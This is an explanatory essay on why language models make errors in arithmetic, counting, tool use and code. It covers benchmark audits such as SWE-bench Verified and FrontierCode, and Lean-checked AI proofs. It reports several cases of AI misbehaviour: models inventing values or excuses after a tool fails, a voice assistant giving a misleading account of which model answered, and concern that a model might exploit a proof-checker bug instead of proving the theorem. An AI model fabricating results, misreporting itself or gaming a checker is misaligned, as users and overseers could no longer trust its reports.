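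In another experiment, the researchers looked for the longest list of words whose numbers a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without reasoning first, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't manage more than six words. Among models that did reason first, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the formula, 120 steps require a step accuracy of 99.81 percent and 2,176 steps require 99.99 percent, so a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point per step would be enough to explain an eighteenfold difference in length. These step accuracies are only rough equivalents, since a reasoning model can check its work and add a list in any order.

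The same model, GPT-5, got a noticeable share of Bie and colleagues' two-number sums wrong, so a task that most people would find far more tedious than those sums can evidently be easier for a model.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that failures on long tasks, including puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, may come from mistakes in carrying out a plan and don't prove that a model can't reason. Because their task gave the model the plan in the prompt, it shows that such mistakes can be enough to cause failure, but not how often they cause it in other tasks. The researchers consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, because real work involves many more possible actions, and more than one can be correct.

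### When a model can repair a mistake

Every version of the formula so far assumes that mistakes are never corrected. But suppose a reasoning model adds 147 and 291 and writes 338, then checks by subtraction, notices that it forgot to carry, and changes its answer to 438. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because only the final answer counts.

One commenter on the online post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* used this kind of case to argue that the probability of error can fall as well as rise while a model writes. Another doubted that this solves the general problem. The doubt is reasonable, because the example shows that a model can correct its errors but not how often it does.

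How often a system recovers from its errors strongly affects how it does on long tasks. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track. Suppose a system goes off track at 1 percent of the steps it starts on track, and recovers at 10 percent of the steps it starts off track. Over a long task, the share of time it spends on track settles at 0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 91 percent. With no recovery, it would still be on track after 1,000 steps in only about 4 attempts out of 100,000. Miranda expects recovery to be easiest when a strict checker, such as the one for the Lean proof language, can reject a bad step so the system can try again.

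Theoretical results depend on the same choice. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyses how output quality declines with length, assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption holds for a sum written straight down, but not for a chain of thought that leads to a separate answer. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies training, in the realistic case where the model can't match its data perfectly. It concludes that training can in principle avoid the build-up of errors, but that efficient methods can only partly avoid it.

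LeCun's formula still holds if *e* counts only the mistakes that the model never repairs, since any fixed rate of such mistakes will ruin a long enough task. But the formula can't then be used to predict how long a task can be before models stop being useful, because *e* could be 1 percent or 0.001 percent. Lowering *e* also doesn't seem to require the redesign LeCun had in mind, which was to replace models that generate text with ones that predict abstract representations, since GPT-5 still writes one token at a time.

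### Why progress in arithmetic could look sudden

Compounding also helps to explain a puzzling jump in addition scores from the time of GPT-3. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that models with 6 and 13 billion parameters scored 1 and 8 percent on three-digit addition, while the larger GPT-3 scored 80 percent. Researchers called such abilities emergent, meaning that they were absent in smaller models, present in larger ones and hard to predict.

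*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) attributed most of these jumps to the scoring. Under exact match, a five-digit answer counts only if all five digits are right, so steady progress on single digits looks like a sudden jump in whole answers. A model that gets each digit right 50 percent of the time gets about 3 percent of answers right. At 70 percent per digit it gets 17 percent, at 90 percent it gets 59 percent, and at 99 percent it gets 95 percent.

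When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted how many tokens of an answer were wrong, the GPT-3 family's progress in arithmetic looked much smoother. They also blamed small tests for making progress look abrupt. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a test of 100 problems, and so appear to lack the ability.

Berti and colleagues question whether partial credit measures skill in arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is 7,000 below the correct sum of 9724. They also attribute some of the smoothness to plotting accuracy on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from 10 to 100 percent look modest. Scores on some other tasks, including one in arithmetic, jumped even with partial credit.

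Chance may also play a part. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained 200 to 250 small transformers of each size on counting and on addition with reversed digits, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. Around a certain size, some runs learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size, but a series with one model of each size could show either a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the seeds. In the paper's language experiments, the split between good and bad runs could remain visible under continuous measures, so scoring can't be the whole explanation.

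The jumps also seem to smooth out when more models are compared. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Sun and Wang compared thousands of open models on twelve tests and found no sharp transition on any test. A jump in exact-match arithmetic scores between three GPT-3 models was therefore poor evidence that general reasoning had suddenly appeared, even if some models learn particular skills abruptly.

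### Better at multiplying, barely better at counting

Results from 2025 and 2026 show that exact skills improve unevenly. *LLM Mental Math* (2025) is an informal test in which 67 models multiplied seven pairs of numbers, five times each. The pairs range from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models did best, getting six of the seven products right, and no model got the nine-digit one. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, also a recent model, got only 10.

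The improvement on the hardest product is less certain than it looks. In the 2025 run, JavaScript had rounded the expected answer, so the test may have marked a correct reply as wrong, and nobody reran the older models after the correction. The two numbers are also a memorable pair that could well appear in training text. Five correct answers are weak evidence of reliability, since a model with a 55 percent chance of success would get all five right about one time in twenty. Even so, perfect scores on all seven products are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can't do long multiplication.

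Counting has improved much less. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models rows of identical items, such as the letter *a* separated by commas, and asked how many there were. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (2026) reached 317. From the oldest models to the newest, median capacity grew by a factor of only 1.6, while the amount of text models can take in at once grew about eightyfold.

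Models counted almost perfectly up to some length and then failed abruptly. Compounding slips don't explain this limit, because they would lower accuracy gradually. If constant, independent slips reduced a model's accuracy to 50 percent at 100 items, accuracy would be 80 percent at 32 items and 20 percent at 232. In the tests, accuracy typically fell from above 80 to below 20 percent within a tenth of the model's capacity, or about 10 items for a capacity of 100. The length at which models failed also depended on the symbols. One leading model counted 89 letters separated by commas, but only 19 when section signs (§) separated them.

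Reasoning did not help the typical model either. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, and the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Some models gained a lot and others lost. Of six open models they examined more closely, two gained 64 and 113 percent in capacity. Another lost 40 percent; in its chains of thought, it counted the items again in groups and ran out of space.

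Dai and Fan argue that a chain of thought can store a running value only if the model can find its place again in the input. A model that has written "37 so far" has no way to identify which of the identical letters was the 37th. When models had to track four objects through a series of swaps, reasoning raised capacity in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6. This may also be why GPT-5 could add up numbers for more than 2,000 words when no model could count 628 identical items, since different words help a model find its place.

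Rows of identical letters are rare in practice, but Dai and Fan suspect that counting them depends on keeping track of a state that the text never records, which also matters for long tasks. Across 24 models, counting capacity correlated with METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, even after they controlled for general capability (a partial correlation of 0.74). The result also survived a correction for their having screened 66 benchmarks. But they couldn't establish that knowing a model's counting capacity improves predictions of its METR result, and they don't claim that a model has to count well to complete long tasks.

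## What a calculator or code interpreter changes

Calculators don't make carrying errors, so giving a language model one is the obvious way to stop it from getting sums wrong. In the addition tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, usually by writing a short Python script. It still made some mistakes, because sometimes it didn't use the tool and sometimes it copied the tool's answer wrongly.

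The idea of combining models with other programs goes back to the time of GPT-3. In PAL (program-aided language models, 2023), Gao and colleagues had a model write its solution to a word problem as a program, and an interpreter did the calculating. Schick and colleagues trained Toolformer (2023) to insert calls to a calculator and other tools into its text. Such tools are now part of ordinary products. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes reasoning models that run Python during a chain of thought. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes how such a model can alternate between reasoning and tool calls until it is ready to answer. Variables stay in memory between calls, so later scripts can reuse them.

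### Where a tool-assisted calculation can go wrong

Suppose a school buys 127 boxes of 82 pencils, hands out 1,250 pencils, and asks a chatbot how many are left. The model has to use a code interpreter instead of answering directly, and write a call such as `print(127*82 - 1250)`. The interpreter has to run the code, and the model then has to copy the output, 9164, into its answer.

A model may not recognise that it needs a tool for a small multiplication, and so do it itself and get it wrong. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) raises this possibility and gives an example. When GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, had no tools and had to answer with only a number, it got every product of two numbers up to 126 right. But for 127 × 82 it gave 10,314, which is 100 too low, though nothing about this product marks it as riskier than 126 × 82.

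*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well four small open models decide when to use a calculator. Each model first answered 4,000 arithmetic questions ten times each without tools. A calculator counted as necessary for a question if the model got it wrong at least once. When each model was then offered a calculator, between 26.5 and 54.0 percent of its decisions about whether to use it were wrong by this standard, depending on the model.

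Those percentages combine unnecessary calculator calls, which waste time but don't necessarily make an answer wrong, with the more serious mistake of not calling the calculator when it's needed. Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calls on 38.2 percent of the questions and missed necessary ones on only 3.5 percent. Llama-3.2-3B failed to call the calculator on three quarters of the questions that it couldn't answer reliably.

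Simple classifiers could often predict from a model's internal state whether it needed a tool for an arithmetic question. Cheng and colleagues found that in most of the wrong decisions about whether to use one, the internal state indicated the right choice but the model made the other. They call this a gap between knowing and doing. "Knowing" may be too strong, since a classifier could be detecting something like the length of the numbers, which the model might not use in deciding whether to call a tool.

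Larger models also skip useful calls. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with no tool, with a required tool call, and with a choice of whether to make one. On GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 school-style word problems with the original small numbers replaced by large ones, GPT-5.5 skipped many calculator calls that would have corrected its answer. The researchers capped replies at 512 tokens, so the models had little room for written working. Models also call tools they don't need. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when all the tools on offer were irrelevant to the question, leading models avoided calling them only 80.2 percent of the time on average.

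A model that decides to use a tool still has to write the right call. If it writes `127*82 + 1250`, the interpreter will correctly return 11664, which is the wrong number of pencils. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) separates such planning errors from calculation errors in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, (4 + 5) × 3 makes 27 from 3, 4 and 5. A model that writes 4 × 5 + 3 = 23 has calculated correctly but made a planning error, because the result isn't 27. A calculator would prevent only calculation errors. The model in the study often made these with both three and four numbers, but planning errors became much more common with four.

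In Wu and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 27B chose to use the calculator on all 1,000 plain multiplications and got nearly all of them right. On GSM-Hard, it used the calculator on 94 percent of the problems but got only 56 percent right.

Programming assistants make many more kinds of call, so they have more ways to get one wrong. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs of coding agents, which are models that work on software through a series of tool calls. It counted calls based on wrong assumptions about the agent's environment. At least one such call appeared in 46.6 percent of failed runs and 32.3 percent of successful ones, so agents can often recover from a bad call.

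### When the tool doesn't run, or returns nothing useful

A model can write a valid tool call that is never executed. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports 469 wrong answers that commercial models gave without any tool having run. In 462 of these cases, the model had written the call and a final answer in the same response. The surrounding software looked for a final answer first and stopped when it found one, so the answer contained whatever result the model had expected from the tool. Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61 percent of its runs with this software and in 93.5 percent with its own built-in format for calls. The failures were therefore partly due to the software.

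Tools can also run and return nothing usable. A script that calculates 127 × 82 but forgets to print it gives the model an empty result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested how models respond to similar failures, using 1,024 questions about the internal systems of organisations. In 14.10 percent of the replies, the model either stated a value that the tool's output couldn't support or refused with a made-up excuse. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the output showed that something had gone wrong. It dropped to 0.87 percent when one more sentence in the instructions told the model to write whether the retrieval had worked before giving its answer. Since one sentence can nearly remove this weakness, it is unlikely to be a deep limit on what the model can do, but users of a product without that sentence will still get the invented values.

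*PruneTIR* (2026) found that runs with more failed tool calls were more likely to end in a wrong answer. In the cases the researchers examined closely, the model either kept retrying until it ran out of turns or stopped checking and rushed to a conclusion. The failed calls may not be the whole cause, since a hard problem could produce both failed calls and a wrong answer.

### Reading the result and copying it

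A model that has worked on a problem before calling a tool may already have an answer, and if the tool returns a different one, the model has to choose between them. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the smallest distance between the origin and the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9. The model's code correctly returned 17 for the square of that distance, but the model had reached 18 by its own reasoning and answered 18.

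One study used a language model to sort through more than 32,000 solutions by open models trained to use a code interpreter. Between 40 and 60 percent of the wrong solutions contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the tool's output, and the model followed its own reasoning in over half of these conflicts. For every model and test in the study, at least 15 percent of the errors came from the model rejecting a correct tool output.

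Always trusting the tool would be a mistake too, because the code may calculate the wrong thing. Xu and colleagues instead told the model to accept the result if it had assigned high probabilities to the tokens of its code, and to think again otherwise. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points without further training, so the models had evidently not been using information that was already available.

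In another setting, models relied too heavily on their tools. *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis* (2026) gave models reports from music software and asked questions about the pieces. When a report stated the conclusion, the models repeated it, even if it was wrong. When a report gave only measurements, leaving the model one step from the answer, accuracy dropped by up to 43 percentage points. Newer models may be better at working out the answer. On the hardest questions, which required two steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 15 percent, while Gemini 3.6 Flash, which reasons before it answers, scored 86 percent.

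A model with a calculator still has to copy the result into its answer, and even rare slips add up over a 100-digit sum. Small models can do far worse. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B to square 1,000 numbers of up to 40 digits, it called the calculator every time and got none of them right. Several other models solved almost all of the same examples with the same calculator, so Llama must have either written bad calls or failed to carry the results into its answers.

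### The e's in "seventeen"

A stronger model can also serve as a kind of tool. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* described a voice model that can pass harder reasoning to other connected models and tools. Three days later, a content creator called Husk posted a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode said that the word "seventeen" contains three e's, when it has four. The voice mode spelled the word correctly several times but still counted three.

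The voice mode also gave the impression that it was running on GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship at the time. According to Landymore's *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (2026), an OpenAI employee replied that it was running on the older GPT-Live-1, which could have passed the question to a more powerful model but hadn't. When Husk asked why a user's repeated objections hadn't triggered a handover, the employee conceded that this was a "good point".

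GPT-6 apparently never received the question, so the video is poor evidence of whether it would have counted correctly. The video is better evidence about ChatGPT as a product. Users can't see which model is answering, and in this case the model's own account was misleading. The failure resembles a skipped calculator call, except that even the user's corrections didn't prompt one. A single clip can't show how often this happens.

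### Should testers judge the model or the system?

OpenAI's employee was in effect defending the model, while Husk was complaining about the product. The same disagreement comes up whenever someone cites a wrong sum as evidence about AI. One position is that a fair test covers the system people use, including its tools, just as we let people have pen and paper. On this view, a model that reliably uses Python for its sums can do sums in the only sense that matters to an employer.

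The comparison with pen and paper fits some tools better than others. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) studied state space models, a type of network whose memory stays the same size however long the text gets. They proved that without tools, such a model must eventually fail at tasks like addition as the numbers grow, even if it writes out its working. They then gave a small model an external memory that it could read and write step by step. After training on worked examples using numbers of at most five digits, it could add 1,000-digit numbers.

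The memory tool only stored and returned digits, so the model had to carry out the addition itself. A calculator does the addition for the model. Success with an external memory is therefore good evidence that a model has learned a procedure, whereas success with a calculator mainly shows that it can set up the problem and use the result. Malach and colleagues recommend using state space models as agents with tools, where their fixed-size memory matters less.

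The opposing view is that tools hide a weakness, which returns whenever the model doesn't call one. Sato gives several practical reasons to expect this. A model might skip the call to save time or space when a multiplication comes up during a long chain of reasoning. Systems without tools are also simpler to maintain, so some developers will prefer them. Sato accepts that an agent with a calculator might multiply numbers of any size without error, but tests models without one to learn what they can do on their own.

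Bie and colleagues accept that tools or special training could probably fix addition, but they doubt that repairing each unforeseen weakness after it is found will lead to reliable general-purpose systems. Their doubt is the strongest reason to test models without tools, because people already have a perfect tool for sums but none for most other tasks. This reason depends on errors in sums being typical of errors elsewhere, which the addition results can't establish by themselves.

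Some critics, including Gary Marcus, argue for hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic parts that follow explicit rules. The success of code execution partly supports their view, since a model with a Python interpreter is already a simple hybrid. But most of the failures described above occurred at the interface between the model and the tool. A hybrid system would still need to decide when to use its symbolic part, translate the question for it and interpret the result.

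Much of the dispute goes away once the question is specific, because each way of testing answers a different one:

| What the tester allows | What the result shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No tools and no working | What the model can do in the forward passes that produce the answer | GPT-5.2 on 127 × 82 |
| Working but no tools | Whether the model can carry out a method by itself | GPT-5 adding up a list of more than 2,000 numbers |
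| A compulsory tool call | Whether the model can set up a calculation and use the result | Llama 3.2 3B squaring long numbers |
| A tool the model may use | Whether it also recognises when it needs the tool | Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution |
| The finished product | What answer a user will get | ChatGPT's voice mode on "seventeen" |

For puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, testers also choose whether to let the model write a program that produces the moves.

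Comparing these conditions can also show where a model goes wrong. If it does well when a call is compulsory and badly when it has a choice, it needs to get better at deciding when to call. Llama 3.2 3B had a different problem. Wu and colleagues found that making it use the calculator on GSM-Hard corrected 10 of its wrong answers but made 219 of its right answers wrong. When it could choose, it called the calculator on 97 percent of the problems and scored 2 percent. When they allowed it to call on only a fifth of the problems, its score rose to 14 percent.

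## What errors in code show, and what running and checking it changes

A calculator does part of a sum for the model. When the model writes a program, a computer can test the finished answer by running it.

Suppose someone asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and gives two examples. The median of 3, 1, 2 is 2, and the median of a list containing only 5 is 5. The model writes:

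```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the item in the middle, so it passes both examples. But a list of even length has no single middle item, so its median is halfway between the two central numbers. The median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 2.5, and the function returns 3.

The code also crashes on an empty list, though it's debatable whether that is a mistake. The request didn't mention empty lists, and some programmers would want an error message while others would want a zero. Sums don't have this ambiguity because each has only one correct answer.

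Whether a program passes also depends on which inputs the tester chooses. A tester who tried only lists of odd length would mark this function as correct.

### Five ways to get a median wrong

| Kind of error | Example | What usually exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Leaving out a bracket | Python refuses to start the program |
| Invented package or interface | Calling `numbers.median()`, which Python lists don't have | The program stops when it reaches the call |
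| Wrong logic | Returning 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 | A test that happens to use a list of even length |
| Misread requirement | Returning the mean | A test, or a complaint from the person who asked |
| Working code that a maintainer would reject | Adding a new function to a project that already uses Python's own `statistics.median` | Someone who knows the project reads the change |

Running the code quickly exposes syntax errors and invented names, and the error message usually includes the line number. An invented package is more dangerous if an attacker has published harmful software under that name, because the program may then run without an error. Other kinds of mistakes can easily go unnoticed in a test run.

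Benchmarks usually report a single pass rate that covers all of these errors. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 1,800 pieces of unfinished code in six programming languages and ran the completed versions against hidden tests. The best model passed 43.5 percent of the time on a single attempt. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, based the tasks on more than a billion real uses of code completion but deliberately favoured situations in which people often rejected or rewrote the suggestion. The result therefore doesn't show how often a programmer would see failures in everyday use.

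One group of DevBench tasks involves complicated syntax, such as deeply nested structures. GPT-5.5 passed 51.4 percent of these and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 32.4 percent. The failures aren't all syntax errors, since a completion with correct syntax still fails if it computes the wrong thing.

Another group tests whether a model can work out requirements from the surrounding code. In one example, the model has to write a method that resumes a paused subscription. The rest of the code implies that a waiting period must have passed first, and that every change of status should go through an existing helper function that keeps the audit log consistent. A method that only set the status to "active" would resume the subscription but leave the log incomplete.

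METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) comes closer to sorting errors by kind. METR asked four maintainers from three Python projects to review changes by five models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human-written changes, so METR treated a model with a 34 percent approval rate as reaching half the human level. After this adjustment, METR concluded that the maintainers would merge only about half of the 265 AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests.

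The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude Opus 4 produced hardly more acceptable changes than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it failed the tests less often and more often failed only on style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

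Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the rejections as a limit on what the models can do, and it expects better prompting to remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. The rejections are better evidence about the tests, which passed a lot of code that maintainers would have rejected.

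### When the test is wrong

METR took its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before it was fixed. It passes if its change makes certain failing tests succeed and breaks nothing else, and it never sees the tests. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after experts screened 1,699 candidate problems, and developers came to quote their models' scores on it with each release.

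OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4 percent of the problems.

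In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that weren't in the description. The task in one problem is to make a diagram-drawing tool take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests required work beyond what was described. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once and the tests check all three.

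The 82 faulty problems make up about 16 percent of the set. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

Some models had nevertheless passed problems that should have been almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned that Django had perhaps added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", information that could only have come from later versions of the software. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about the problems. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of the description and the fix from a problem's identification number alone. Every model tested had evidently been trained on at least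 some of the material.

Unfair tests make a model look worse than it is and remembered solutions make it look better, so nobody can tell from a score of 80 percent which effect is larger. The research group Epoch AI, which runs its own evaluations on the set, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

METR had found much less wrong with the tests. Its maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one. But OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing and asked whether the tests would reject a working solution, while METR asked whether a maintainer would merge particular failed changes. METR's method could miss unfair tests, because a change can be bad even when the test that rejected it is unfair.

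OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It later audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70 percent, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks accept incomplete solutions because their tests check too little, which human reviewers thought was the main fault in 9.4 percent of the public tasks.

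The audits make failures weaker evidence of a model's limitations, especially for the best models. A strong model solves most of the sound problems, so bad questions make up a larger share of its remaining failures. Anyone who wants to argue from those failures has to read them first to check that the questions were sound.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to build the maintainers' judgement into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the marking criteria and decided which were blockers, meaning criteria a change must meet before they would merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on the number and weight of the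 other criteria it meets.

Some of FrontierCode's criteria are ordinary tests. Others check whether the change leaves unrelated files alone, or use a language model to grade the style. If the model writes its own tests, FrontierCode runs them on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the repair can't be detecting the fault.

In one task, the model must create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning that a program prints. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to the same place. The user sees the correct output, but if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer treated this as a blocker, so the change scores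 zero.

That standard is sensible for code that other people will have to modify for years, but harsh for judging whether the model can write a program that works. Lu and colleagues would probably agree, since they built the test on the premise that models can already write correct code.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, made the tasks larger. Their reference solutions change 89 percent more lines on average than those in version 1.1, the previous edition. Scores fell, and by very different amounts:

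| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in the comparison it published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A change that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style, so this score is not the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge. 100 percent shouldn't be taken as the human level either, because METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted.

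Cognition sells coding models, so it has an interest in the results of such tests. It is some reassurance that its own model, SWE-2, has the lowest score of the six on the new version. The tasks are private, to keep them out of training data, but others can run them. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives each model 132 tasks, three times each, under the same rule about blockers, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

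The six models were less than 8 points apart on version 1.1 and are almost 22 points apart on version 2.0. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports a similar case from Terminal-Bench, in which models carry out tasks by typing commands. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-2 scored 92.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra 89.9 percent. On Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 57.9 percent. The two models scored about the same on the older test even though GPT-6 Astra was considerably stronger, so it is as hard to generalise from success on an easy test as from failure on a faulty one.

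### Writing, running and repairing

A coding agent can find and fix errors in a program by running it. For example, it can write the median function, test it on 1, 2, 3, 4 and see that the function returned 3 instead of the expected 2.5. The agent then adds a rule for lists of even length and runs the tests again. It keeps revising and testing until every test passes or it runs out of time.

Checking repeated attempts can make a system reliable even when the model is not. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in only 5 percent of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. If a checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, the user sees only right answers, though the low success rate adds time and expense.

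Even if a checker lets through only a small share of wrong answers, they can make up much of what it accepts. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, of which 500 are right and 9,500 are wrong. If the checker accepts all the right answers and 1 percent of the wrong ones, it accepts 95 wrong answers, which is 16 percent of everything it accepts. If it lets through 10 percent of the wrong ones, about two thirds of what it accepts is wrong. Making more attempts doesn't help, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. A more accurate model does help. If half the attempts were right, the checker that lets through 1 percent would accept only about one wrong answer in a hundred.

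Ordinary software tests miss some faults, as METR's maintainers found, because they try a limited number of inputs and can't detect a fault that nobody thought to test for. A model's repeated attempts also aren't independent. A model with a persistent error may write the same wrong function a hundred times, so it matters that the agent can read the error message instead of just trying again.

### Seventeen million lines

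Mathematicians have a much stricter checker in Lean, a programming language in which a proof is written as a program. A small component called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from what came before.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncaught mistake, the chance that the whole proof was correct would be about four in 100 million. This is the compounding problem from LeCun's argument, and Lean removes it by catching the mistakes. Lean can also check intermediate results separately, so a failure in one place needn't spoil work elsewhere. When Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in the year, it proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing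 Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

We therefore can't tell from the finished proof how often Claude made mistakes while writing it. Claude could have thrown away thousands of bad steps for every good one. But a checker only filters ideas and doesn't supply them, so a writer who never produced the right steps would never get a proof through Lean. The proof is strong evidence of what Alpöge and Claude can do together, but hardly any evidence of Claude's reliability without a checker.

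Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that about 45 percent of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October batch of mathematics came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers, none of which came with Lean code, because of a sign error. A wrong sign is about as elementary a mistake as a missed carry, but it can invalidate advanced research when the proof isn't checked.

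### What the proof is a proof of

The Lean and Mathlib communities checked more than whether Lean accepted Alpöge's files. Dozens of people compiled the files, and two separate tools compared the final theorem with the expert-vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Several checkers other than Lean's own then checked the exported proof.

They used several checkers because a checker can have bugs too. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that some people worried a model might exploit one instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Breitner hadn't seen a model do this unless someone had told it to. He wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, as long as standard set theory is sound. Con-leche was one of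 the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable one of 300,000. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the compact version passed six checkers and proves exactly the same five statements as the original. It is less than a two-hundredth as long, so the original's 17 million lines are a poor measure of how difficult the proof was.

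People still have to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the part a person has to read, which is only about twenty lines long. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis concerns a function called zeta, whose input *s* can be any complex number. If zeta of *s* is zero, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* must be ½. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because zeta is zero at −2 and the real part of −2 isn't ½.

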